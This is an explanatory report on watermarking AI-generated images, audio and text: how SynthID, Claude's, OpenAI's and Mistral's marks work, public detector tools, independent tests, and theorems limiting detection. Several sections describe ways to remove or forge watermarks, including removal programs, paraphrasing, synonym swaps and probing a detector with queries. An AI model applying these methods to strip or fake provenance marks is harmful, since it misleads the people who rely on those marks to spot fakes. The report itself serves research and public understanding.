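SynthID marks each frame of a video and can mark the soundtrack separately. Google's checker can therefore report, for example, that it found a mark in the sound between seconds 10 and 20 but none in the pictures. This is useful for clips that combine a real recording with a synthetic voice.

The audio mark is part of the sound wave. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that it survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. MP3 saves space by discarding details that people can barely hear. An inaudible watermark consists of such details, so it has to be designed to survive the compression.

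Neural codecs are a harder test for audio watermarks. One network reduces the sound to a compact code and another rebuilds it, which can change the sound wave without changing how it sounds. Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested four audio watermarks in *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* and found that neural compression was the greatest challenge, even for methods whose training had included it. Google lists only conventional edits as examples of what its audio watermark survives, which is little evidence of how it would fare with a neural codec.

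### From Google's products to a shared mark

Google DeepMind (2023) introduced SynthID on 29 August 2023 as a test version for some customers of its Imagen image generator. By May 2025 Google had marked more than 10 billion items. A year later the total was over 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio, according to PPC Land. YouTube now adds an AI label automatically when it finds the mark, and the uploader cannot change the label.

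The system became more useful to outsiders when Google's competitors adopted it. On 19 May 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and its developer interface. It extended the watermark to supported audio on 31 July. NVIDIA uses SynthID for video from its Cosmos models, and the South Korean company Kakao has also adopted it. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, adopted it in June (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*).

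Fact-checkers have already benefited. In September 2026 a picture circulated in Britain showing the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) reports that the picture contained a SynthID watermark showing that it came from OpenAI's tools. Before May, an OpenAI image that had lost its Content Credentials would not have had a SynthID watermark either.

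Until recently, most people could check only for one company's output at a time. *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced that Google's chatbot could check for images made with Google's AI, and Google added video a month later. In March 2026, Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* stated that Gemini could recognise only content from Google's tools, even though other companies had started to use SynthID. Google's separate website, SynthID Detector, had a waiting list that gave priority to journalists and researchers. It opened to everyone on 7 October 2026, according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026).

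| Public tool | Open to everyone since | Which marks it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | November 2025 for images, December 2025 for video | SynthID from Google's tools |
| OpenAI's verification tool | May 2026 for images, July 2026 for audio | SynthID from OpenAI's tools, and Content Credentials |
| SynthID Detector | October 2026 | SynthID from Google and partners |

Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao among the partners whose content the new detector recognises, and Apple is due to join them. All these tools run on the companies' own servers, so anyone who checks a confidential picture has to send it to one of them.

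### Tests by reporters and fact-checkers in 2026

Independent testing has mostly supported Google's claims about the mark itself but exposed problems in the tools that read it. Ars Technica reported its conclusion in *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (July 2026). A French account of the article, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, describes the mark as particularly resistant to edits and compression, but says platforms' tools do not work together well enough for the mark to solve the misinformation problem.

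In a January test, Gemini gave conflicting answers about the same picture. The White House had posted a picture that showed the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest, but another photograph of the scene showed her composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes how reporters gave Gemini the White House picture and a cropped, re-encoded copy, and asked it to look for SynthID. Gemini's first answer was that Google's AI had probably generated or modified both. A few hours later, its answer was that the picture was authentic, with no mention of SynthID. In a third test, the answer was that SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI. Google could not reproduce the first answer. The reporters had no other way to check for the mark, so they could not tell whether the first answer was a false alarm or the third had missed a real mark.

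Fact-checkers at Lead Stories (2026) found a possible explanation in July. Gemini mixed up the results when they checked several files in the same conversation. After they gave it an unmarked image, it found no mark in a video that definitely had one. They suspected that the decoder worked correctly but the chatbot returned the wrong result, and they recommended starting a new conversation for every file. A standalone site like SynthID Detector avoids this problem because it doesn't use a chatbot to report the decoder's result.

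False alarms continued after that site opened. Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied this, and Google updated the tool after the investigation. The results are also hard to interpret because, according to Google's help page, a detected mark means that AI created or edited all or part of the picture. A retouched photograph can therefore get the same result as a complete fabrication.

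Passing a picture through another AI model tests a watermark more harshly than cropping or compression does, because the second model redraws fine detail. Gowal and colleagues made sure that SynthID survives weaker, freely available models of this kind, but they do not claim that it survives stronger ones.

### Deliberate removal

Researchers have repeatedly defeated image watermarks. TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them* describes an early study, co-written by the computer scientist Soheil Feizi, in which researchers defeated every watermark they tested. In 2024, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference held a watermark-removal contest called "Erasing the Invisible". The winning team reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks with negligible damage to the images.

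University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* describes UnMarker, a program that can remove watermarks without information about where a picture came from or which watermark it has. It worked more than half the time in tests on several systems, including SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature. The title overstates this result, since a watermark that survives even a minority of attacks still helps identify some fakes, though an attacker who wants to spread a single picture may need to succeed only once.

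A weaker claim attracted more attention in 2026. A software developer known as Aloshdenny said he had reverse-engineered SynthID and could strip the mark from pictures and insert it into others. TechYes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered* reports that Google denied this. The developer published a 91% fall in one measure of the hidden signal, which is different from the share of pictures that Google's detector fails to recognise. PPC Land notes that nobody had independently reproduced his measurements.

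Watermarks added during generation can still be removed. In *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026) tested several schemes of this type against attackers who had no access to the generator. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that the detector scores a marked picture above an unmarked one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. After a removal attack, the AUC fell below 0.1 for four schemes, which means the attacked pictures scored lower than pictures that had never been marked in more than nine out of ten comparisons.

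### A forged mark on a real photograph

Zhu and colleagues also tested forgery. Using one leaked watermarked picture, an attacker could alter unmarked pictures so that the detectors classified them as watermarked, with an AUC of nearly 1. The tests covered other watermarking schemes, not SynthID, and no independent test shows a comparable success rate against Google's system. The result is still worrying because a false watermark can do more harm than a missing one.

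Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 pictures are AI-made and 400 of these still have a readable mark. Suppose also that the detector finds all 400 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the 9,000 real photographs, or about 9. Roughly 98% of its flags are then correct, and about 6% of the pictures without a flag are AI-made. Without a detector, viewers would put the chance that any given picture is AI-made at 10%. Stripping the mark from a fake lowers that estimate only to 6%, while forging a mark on a real photograph raises it to 98%.

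Removing a watermark therefore mostly deprives people of information, while forging one gives them strong evidence for something false. A forged mark might make a witness's recording of a crime seem invented. Forgeries also make genuine marks weaker evidence. If attackers put false marks on 100 of the real photographs in this example, only about 79% of the flags would be correct.

SynthID has some protection against this. During training, Google discourages patterns that would still work if copied to another picture, so each mark depends on the content of its picture. Gowal and colleagues also suggest combining the watermark with a database of fingerprints. A picture would then count as Google's output only if it had the right payload and resembled something Google's systems had produced. Google would have to delete old fingerprints after a time to limit storage costs and chance matches.

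### How defenders respond

The computer scientist Tom Goldstein, quoted in the TRAILS article, sees watermarking as harm reduction because it catches less skilled attempts at fakery, even though sophisticated people will always evade it. Feizi doubts that watermarking is a good use of a company's resources. Which of them is right depends partly on who makes the fakes that matter. Goldstein's argument is strong for a careless user who reposts a picture straight from ChatGPT, but much weaker for a state intelligence service.

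Removing a watermark can also leave evidence. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) argue in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* that an attacker wants a picture to pass as ordinary, and that removing the mark does not ensure this. They ran six removal programs, including UnMarker, on large collections of pictures and trained a separate detector to recognise the output of each. Every detector caught at least 99% of the processed pictures, at a target false positive rate of 1%. A single detector for all six caught 97.62%. They then tested 150 pictures from each of five programs. Only one of the 750 had lost its mark, stayed close to the original and escaped the forensic detector.

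This evidence is encouraging, but the detectors were trained on many examples from the same programs they were tested on, and the study does not show that they would recognise a new one. With a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the rate in Google's evaluation, many of the flagged pictures could be false alarms if few people used such programs. The traces also show only that a picture went through a removal program, and someone could run a genuine photograph through one to make it look suspicious. Finally, Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that, under idealised assumptions, a removal method could leave no trace, so attackers may get better at avoiding detection.

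Zhu and colleagues used a similar trace as a defence. The cleaned pictures in their tests scored abnormally low, so they had the detector look for both abnormally high and abnormally low scores. They also varied the mark's position and the point in the generation process when it is added, depending on what the picture shows, so that one leaked example reveals less about the next. These changes improved resistance to the three removal and three forgery attacks they tried.

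Companies can also restrict access to their detectors, because an attacker who can submit altered pictures and see the results learns which changes defeat the watermark. Gowal and colleagues mention query limits as one countermeasure, and a waiting list has a similar effect. But a detector that few people can use does little to help the public. When Google opened SynthID Detector to everyone in October 2026, it made the watermark more useful but also let attackers test their changes.

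*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) presents a watermark designed to resist removal by attackers who can query the detector in batches. Lee and Chang first showed that an earlier scheme, proven secure against attackers who have no detector, fails if attackers can submit a large batch of queries. That scheme protected every picture with the same secret, so an attacker who recovered it once could use it against all later pictures. Their replacement adds a new secret for each picture.

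Lee and Chang then proved a limit on attackers who can send a batch of queries prepared in advance. Up to a negligible difference, no efficient attack removes the mark more often than adding random noise √2 times as strong, or about 41% stronger. If noise of that strength destroys the mark, a clever attacker may destroy it too. The proof also doesn't cover a series of queries in which each depends on the last answer. They tested the scheme on two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, where it preserved picture quality and withstood compression and a targeted removal attack. Google could not simply add the scheme to SynthID, because it works on the starting noise and SynthID marks pictures only after they are finished.

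## The text watermarks of Gemini, Claude and Mistral

Text watermarks steer the choice between words that would do equally well, because a word can't be changed imperceptibly the way a pixel can in an image watermark. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, "overcast" and "grey" may be equally good. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses this sentence to explain that Claude's watermark chooses using a secret key and the few words before it, instead of the random number that ordinary software would use.

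Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral announced their own text watermarks between August and December 2026. Two early proposals explain most of how these systems work. One makes certain words more likely, while the other leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average.

### Green lists and the z-test

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed the first of these. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It raises the probability of every green token, then picks the next token as usual. The lists change with the previous token, so no token is always green.

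To check a text, the detector reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the language model. Let γ be the green share of the vocabulary, T the number of tokens in the text and G the number of green ones. Unmarked text should have about γT green tokens, and the test measures how far G lies above that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a text of 200 tokens would have about 100 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens has 30 more than expected, so its z is about 4.2. Unmarked text exceeds a z of 4 only about 3 times in 100,000.

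In the strictest version of the scheme, the model may use only green tokens. Sixteen tokens are then enough to reach a z of 4, but the model has to write something odd whenever the only sensible word is red. For example, if "dog" is red, the model can't use it to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", as almost any writer would.

A softer version avoids this by multiplying the odds of green tokens by a fixed factor, for example seven. If a green and a red word each had a 50% chance, the green one now has an 87.5% chance. If the green word had only a 1% chance, its chance rises to less than 7%, so the model still nearly always writes the word it should.

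This softer version still makes the model use unlikely words somewhat more often, and a stronger watermark makes the effect larger. Suppose again that one word has a 99% chance and another 1%. Averaged over all the ways the lists could divide them, the unlikely word's chance rises to about 2.2%.

### Aaronson's proposal

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed a way around this in 2022. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token i a number rᵢ between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the token, the software picks the token with the largest value of

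rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 80% and gets the number 0.5, while "grey" has 20% and gets 0.7. The values are 0.5^1.25, or about 0.42, and 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so "overcast" is chosen despite its lower number. The exponent favours likely words just enough that, over many different contexts, "overcast" is chosen 80% of the time and "grey" 20%, as they would be without a watermark.

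The detector recomputes the number of each token in the text. In unmarked text, these numbers average 0.5. In watermarked text, if two tokens were equally likely, the model chose the one with the higher random number, which averages two thirds. If only one token was possible, the model chose it regardless of its number, so the average stays at 0.5.

Engineers call such schemes "distortion-free", but they match the unmarked model's probabilities only on average over many keys or contexts. With one key and one context, the choice is fixed, so a user who asks the same question twice could get the same answer both times, whereas an unmarked model might give two different ones.

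### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's scheme also keeps the probabilities unchanged on average, but it chooses the token differently. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the method. The software first uses the key and the four preceding tokens to give every candidate token a secret score of 0 or 1. It then draws two tokens according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks one at random if the scores are equal.

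Take two words with a probability of one half each:

| What the software draws | Chance | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| The same word twice | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Both words | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Overall | | 0.625 |

The second row averages 0.75 because at least one of two random scores is a 1 three times out of four. Unmarked text averages 0.5 because whoever wrote it chose the words without regard to the scores. In general, the winner's average is 0.5 plus a quarter of the chance that the two draws differ.

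Low-entropy text is hard to mark under that rule. If only one word is possible, both draws are always the same and the average stays at 0.5. If one word has a 99% chance and another 1%, the draws differ about 2% of the time, and the average is only 0.505. With one round of this tournament, a detector would need about 256 choices between two equally likely words to reach a z of 4, but more than 160,000 choices with the 99-to-1 split.

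Averaged over all possible keys, a match between two different tokens favours neither, because each is equally likely to have the higher score. Dathathri and colleagues also allow more than two tokens in each match. This strengthens the watermark but changes the model's probabilities, so they treat it as a separate option for cases where detection matters more than quality.

The real system runs several rounds, with new secret scores each time. With three rounds, it makes eight draws and compares them in pairs until one is left. The *Nature* experiments generally used 30 rounds. More rounds give the detector more evidence per token, but with diminishing returns, because each round leaves less choice for the next. In the two-word example, the average score falls from 0.625 in the first round to about 0.61 in the second. The detector averages the scores of all tokens over all rounds and compares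 the result with a threshold.

Many large services save time by having a small model propose the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. Dathathri and colleagues designed two ways to combine this method with the watermark. One keeps the watermark as easy to detect but may slow the system down, while the other keeps the speed but may make the watermark harder to detect.

They also point out that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. Better models may therefore be harder to watermark.

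### The Gemini experiment

Google tested the scheme by serving watermarked text to part of Gemini's live traffic and comparing its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unmarked text. Across nearly 20 million responses, there was no statistically significant difference, according to Anthropic's summary. In a separate controlled study, people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and also saw no difference in quality.

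This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make individual answers noticeably worse. But ratings of single answers can't show whether answers to the same question have become more alike, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their configuration somewhat reduces variety between responses.

They also found that SynthID-Text was better at detection than Aaronson's method among schemes that preserve the probabilities, and better than a green-list method among those that don't. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2024), in *Watermark for LLM-Generated Text*, wrote that the mark was detectable in as few as 200 tokens. Intento's *What AI watermarking means for automatic translation* gives a more cautious account of the same evaluation, saying that at a false positive rate of 1%, detection becomes reliable only over hundreds of tokens. Both can be right, because a detector may catch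 some 200-token passages and miss many others.

### Keeping repeated answers varied

The schemes that Mistral and OpenAI introduced in 2026 are partly attempts to restore the variety that a fixed key takes away. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a version of Aaronson's method with several sets of keys, called keyrings. The system picks one at random for each request and doesn't reveal which, so two people who ask the same question will often get answers based on different keys. Detection is harder because the keyring used for a given text is unknown. Each additional keyring the detector tries adds another chance of an accidental match, so it needs stronger evidence to report a watermark.

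OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, instead leaves some randomness in each choice. Xiang Li, its technical report's first author, explained it in an interview with Fan (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose "warm" and "cold" are equally likely. With half of the possible keys, the software gives "warm" a 70% chance, and with the other half 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% chance, and either word can appear with any given key. OpenAI measures the randomness the watermark removes in units of entropy and sets a limit on it. A higher limit makes the signal stronger but repeated answers more alike.

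Mistral and OpenAI each found their own scheme at least as good as the others they tested. Mistral compared several schemes at the same loss of variety and detected more marked text with its own, Keyrings, than with SynthID-Text, textGrain or the scheme from *TextSeal2* (2026). OpenAI reported that textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures. These results depend on the model, the type of text and how much variety the tester is willing to give up, and the developers chose all three themselves.

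### Who marks text now

| Company | Scheme | Where the watermark is on |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini, and text from the Gemini API and AI Studio |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | All products with supported Claude models, worldwide |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, in stages; elsewhere only if an API customer turns it on |
| Mistral | Keyrings | Always in the Vibe app; in the API and Studio only if the customer turns it on |

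An API lets other companies build a model into their own products, so the API's settings affect many people who never visit the model maker's site.

Google's text watermark drew little attention for two years. Bergmann (2026) notes in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* that it caused essentially no controversy among Gemini's users, who now number a billion. Even developers using Gemini could be unsure whether its text was watermarked. In the forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, the person who answered gave incorrect information at first, then checked with the team and confirmed that text from the API does carry the watermark. Google signed the EU's Code of Practice on 24 July 2026, as Massin (2026) announced in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

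Anthropic's announcement in August was much more controversial. In mid-September only its newest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, were marking text, according to Bergmann. By early December Anthropic listed 19 models that did, including all its current ones and some older than the EU rules. The models also mark text when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes certain settings. One of these is temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. At a very low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely word, so the watermark can hardly influence the choice.

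Anthropic marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka found this puzzling, since the watermark is applied while the model writes, so a company could in principle turn it on only for European users. A reader replied that Anthropic can't know where a text will end up when the model writes it.

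OpenAI chose the regional approach that Raschka had in mind. It had been slow to adopt any text watermark. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had had a working system for about a year but was divided over releasing it. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI changed course in response to the European law, but warned in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that text watermarks remain an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI planned to introduce the mark for eligible European users over the following weeks and to publish the technology as open source. An essay that an American student generates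 with ChatGPT therefore carries no text watermark by default, while one generated with a current Claude model does.

Mistral started watermarking text on 2 December 2026. The watermark is off by default for developers because some may prefer to add their own marking system at a later stage, according to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*. Mistral's Vibe also marks the output of other companies' models that run in it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben*, lists source code, transcripts and text extracted from scanned pages among the outputs that Mistral leaves unmarked. Customers who run Mistral's models on their own computers must set up the watermark keys themselves. If they don't, their text is unmarked, because the watermark is added by the software that picks the words, not by the model.

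### Who can check for the marks

Anyone can check a text on Mistral's public page. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their text detectors. Anthropic's is open to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups that qualify, and to selected companies that have to check their own Claude output. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case. As Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, most people who wonder whether a text came from Claude therefore have no way to test it.

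OpenAI says it keeps the tool off the public web because the tool could miss watermarks or give false positives. Li told Fan that the restriction also keeps attackers from testing their changes, a concern that also applies to image detectors. Mistral accepts that risk so that teachers and editors can use its check.

Each detector also works only with its own company's key, so someone who wants to rule out all four companies needs access to four detectors.

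### Editing, excerpts and mixed texts

Printing a text or taking a screenshot does no more harm to the watermark than copying and pasting. Changes to the words are a different matter. OpenAI and Mistral have published these detection rates:

| Text | Marked passages detected | Target false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 256 tokens, unedited | 91–95% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI, psychology, 200 tokens, unedited | About 80% | 1% |
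| OpenAI, psychology, 400 tokens, unedited | About 95% | 1% |
| OpenAI, editing test, 400 tokens, unedited | 92% | 1% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% | 1% |
| The same, with 25% replaced | 17% | 1% |

The two companies used different models and texts, so the table doesn't show which watermark is better. OpenAI's rates for mathematics were much lower because a proof or formula allows less choice of words.

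Replacing 10% of the words does more damage than one might expect because such schemes use context. In SynthID-Text, a token's secret scores depend on the four tokens before it, so replacing one token changes its own scores and those of the next four. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, a position keeps its original scores only if its token and the four before it are untouched, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 25% replaced, the probability is about 24%. OpenAI's scheme also uses context, which probably explains most of its losses. A human editor who rewrites only one paragraph should do less damage than one who scatters the same number of changes evenly over the text.

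The original green-list scheme survives editing better because its lists depend on only one preceding token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider an attacker who changes 200 tokens in a text of 1,000 green tokens. Each change can turn at most two tokens red, so at least 600 stay green. With half the vocabulary green, z is still about 6.3. But this calculation assumes a much stronger watermark than a company could use without harming the text.

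Paraphrasing by another model changes far more of the text than swapping a few synonyms does. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of its watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. Raschka agrees that moderate to heavy rewording with an unmarked model can remove it, but says this could make the text worse. Paraphrasing doesn't always remove a watermark completely. In tests on 200-token passages with a green-list watermark, paraphrased by GPT-3.5 or by purpose-built programs, the detector still gave a marked passage a higher score than an unmarked one more than 85% of the time. This is far too unreliable a basis for accusing anyone, because a threshold strict enough to protect innocent writers would miss many of the paraphrased passages.

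Translation by a person, or by a program that adds no watermark of its own, normally removes the watermark as a complete rewrite does, because the watermark is in the choice of words and translation replaces them all. Li hopes that future watermarks will work on the meaning or structure of a text instead of on single tokens, but considers this technically difficult.

A short excerpt contains less evidence even if nobody has edited it. For 50 tokens of the green-list text at the start of this section, with the same 65% share of green tokens, the expected z falls from 4.2 to 2.1, which unmarked text exceeds almost 2% of the time. Adding human writing also lowers z. If someone puts the full 200 marked tokens into a document with 600 human ones, about 300 of which happen to be green, z is again 2.1.

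A detector could examine a document that mixes marked and unmarked text piece by piece, but every piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If the signal is strong enough, a detector may instead flag the whole document when AI wrote only part of it. Mistral warns that its detector may do this, and that it doesn't separate marked text from the unmarked text around it.

### False marks and forgeries

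People rarely produce a watermark by accident. Someone who has read a lot of Claude's output may pick up its style, but can't know which of two synonyms the key makes more likely in a given place. The software engineer Sean Goedecke therefore thinks a person is far more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce its watermark. Detectors such as Pangram have no key and look for typical AI phrasing, so they can mistake that person's writing for AI output.

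Someone who learns the pattern without the key can deliberately forge the watermark. This is easiest when the green list depends on only one preceding token. The list after "the" is then always the same, so a person with a large collection of marked texts could count which words follow "the" unusually often. A longer context makes this much harder, since the same four tokens seldom occur in the same order. But it also makes the watermark more fragile, as the synonym figures show, so a designer has to give up some protection against removal to gain protection against forgery. In a May study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) included the difficulty of learning and forging a mark among its criteria, and called existing techniques promising overall.

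Someone could also make a false accusation with a genuine watermark, by having Claude rework another person's article and then presenting the marked version as proof that a machine wrote it. Anthropic concedes that its detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

### The fear of being called a cheat

Many users worried about this kind of confusion in their own work. After Anthropic's announcement, some said they were cancelling their subscriptions, and programs for removing watermarks spread quickly online. Bergmann says the main fear is that any text that passes through Claude will carry a mark and disgrace its author. He considers this misguided because readers can't see the mark and its strength depends on how many of the words Claude chose. Bergmann writes for IBM, which has signed the same Code of Practice.

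The head of Writer, a company that develops generative AI, claimed that by adding the watermark, Anthropic was effectively treating everything Claude produces as its own property. Anthropic says in response that the watermark does not affect ownership or legal responsibility. The watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, organisation or conversation.

The worry about proofreading is better founded, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) highlighted Anthropic's warning about it. In its later explanation, Anthropic stressed that a positive result is unlikely after light corrections. When Claude fixes only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are the author's, and the watermark can affect only those few corrections.

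Suppose Claude corrects 50 words in an essay of 1,000 tokens, and 65% of these corrections are green. Claude has practically no choice about the next word when it copies the rest, so those tokens are green half the time. The essay then has about 7.5 more green tokens than expected by chance, and z is about 0.5, which is too low to distinguish the essay from unwatermarked text. If Claude had written the whole essay, z would be about 9.5. Claude's detector uses a different test, but the same reasoning applies. The author is safe only if Claude limits itself to corrections, and a request to "improve" an essay can lead it to reword every sentence.

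Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry a watermark, because Claude chooses every word. If a researcher writes a paper in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the English version may test positive even though the research and the argument are entirely her own. Intento, which sells translation software, argues that such text is hard to mark in practice because the original determines the content, a glossary often determines the terms, and translation systems tend to run at a temperature near zero. Both accounts are plausible. If the translation had 55% green tokens, for example, z would be about 1.4 after 200 tokens and 3.2 after 1,000. A detector would then miss a translated product description but might flag a translated paper.

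OpenAI's watermark has the same limitation. Li told Fan that current methods detect only the statistical relation between a text's words and the watermark's key, so they can't distinguish an essay written by AI from one that a person wrote and AI polished. OpenAI warns that a watermark doesn't measure how much of a text is human.

The Next Web (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had not published false positive or false negative rates for Claude's watermark, so teachers and editors could not tell how far to trust a positive result.

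Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* welcomes the move towards transparency but argues that people first need a shared understanding of how to respond to a mark. The Next Web objects that watermarks catch honest users and miss deliberate cheats. A Polish researcher who submits Claude's translation unedited may have to explain herself, while a student who has a second model without a watermark rewrite an entire essay probably won't.

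## Mathematical limits on watermarks and detectors

Better engineering can fix some weaknesses of watermarks and detectors, but others would remain in any system of the same kind. Since 2023, computer scientists have proved several theorems about which weaknesses can be fixed. Some seem to contradict each other, mostly because they start from different assumptions about the text, the attacker and the detector.

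### The best possible detector for unmarked text

The dispute began when Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on detection in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They treat human writing and AI writing as two probability distributions over all possible texts. The detector scores a single text drawn from one of the two. It may use any method, even one that requires perfect knowledge of both distributions.

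The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human texts. For any set of texts, such as all those that contain a semicolon, the chance that an AI text belongs to it may differ from the chance that a human text does. TV is the largest such difference across all possible sets. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common.

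The total variation distance (TV) between AI and human texts is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text is in the set and the probability that a human text is. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.1 and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it can catch at most 11% of AI texts.

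The theorem extends this to all thresholds at once. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It is the same measure as the AUC used for image watermarks: the chance that a random AI text scores above a random human one. The curve can't rise above the false positive rate plus TV, or above 1, and the area under that ceiling gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

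For a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, where guessing would give 0.5. Even a detector with a high AUROC can be too unreliable to justify accusing anyone. With a TV of 0.7, the AUROC could reach 0.955, but the detector would catch at most 71% of AI texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

The theorem doesn't establish how far apart the two distributions are. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models imitate people more closely, so TV shrinks and detection gets harder. They support this with experiments on small networks trained on artificial three-token sequences and on four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. In both experiments, the larger networks' output was closer to the original text. But there are too many possible texts to estimate TV directly, so for GPT-2 they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, which hides most differences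 between texts. Companies also train chatbots to be helpful, not just to imitate people, so a more capable chatbot doesn't necessarily write more like a person.

Test results can show that the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is still large. A detector can catch 90% of AI texts and wrongly flag 1% of human ones only if TV is at least 0.89 for that kind of text. However, someone could train a model to imitate a particular group of writers, and the theorem would then apply to the distance between the model's text and that group's.

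### Longer texts and more samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the inequality but assume that the detector has several independent samples from the same source. Even if single samples are hard to tell apart, the TV between collections of samples approaches 1 as the collections grow, unless the two distributions are identical. In their theorem, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance between the distributions of single samples, so halving that distance quadruples the number needed.

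Suppose that some habit of style appears in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones, independently each time, and that the sentences do not differ in any other way. The TV for one sentence is 0.1. A detector that counts the habit would perform as follows:

| Sentences | AUROC | AI texts caught at a false positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | About 1% |
| 100 | 0.92 | About 38% |
| 400 | 0.998 | About 95% |

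Both theorems hold here. For a text of 400 sentences, the total variation distance is above 0.95, so Sadasivan and colleagues' bound also allows excellent detection. The disagreement is about how much independent evidence a detector gets.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document are often correlated, that a teacher can hardly ask a student for several essays, and that people may write part of what a bot account posts. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that detection stays possible when samples are dependent, but needs more text. In their experiments, the AUROC of ready-made detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as passages got longer. A simple classifier improved from 0.73 to 0.97 when it had two texts from the same source instead of one. Paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15%, but detection still improved with longer texts.

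The premise that human and AI text have different distributions almost certainly holds, because people write in too many ways for a model to match them all exactly. The premise that samples are independent holds less often. Thousands of posts from one automated account come fairly close to meeting it, but a single essay does not.

More text also can't correct a detector that relies on a wrong assumption about how a particular person writes. In the example, a student who naturally uses the habit in 55% of her sentences looks like an AI system, and a second or third essay would only increase the probability the detector assigns to that wrong answer. The detector would need samples that she is known to have written herself.

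### Why no watermark can resist every attacker

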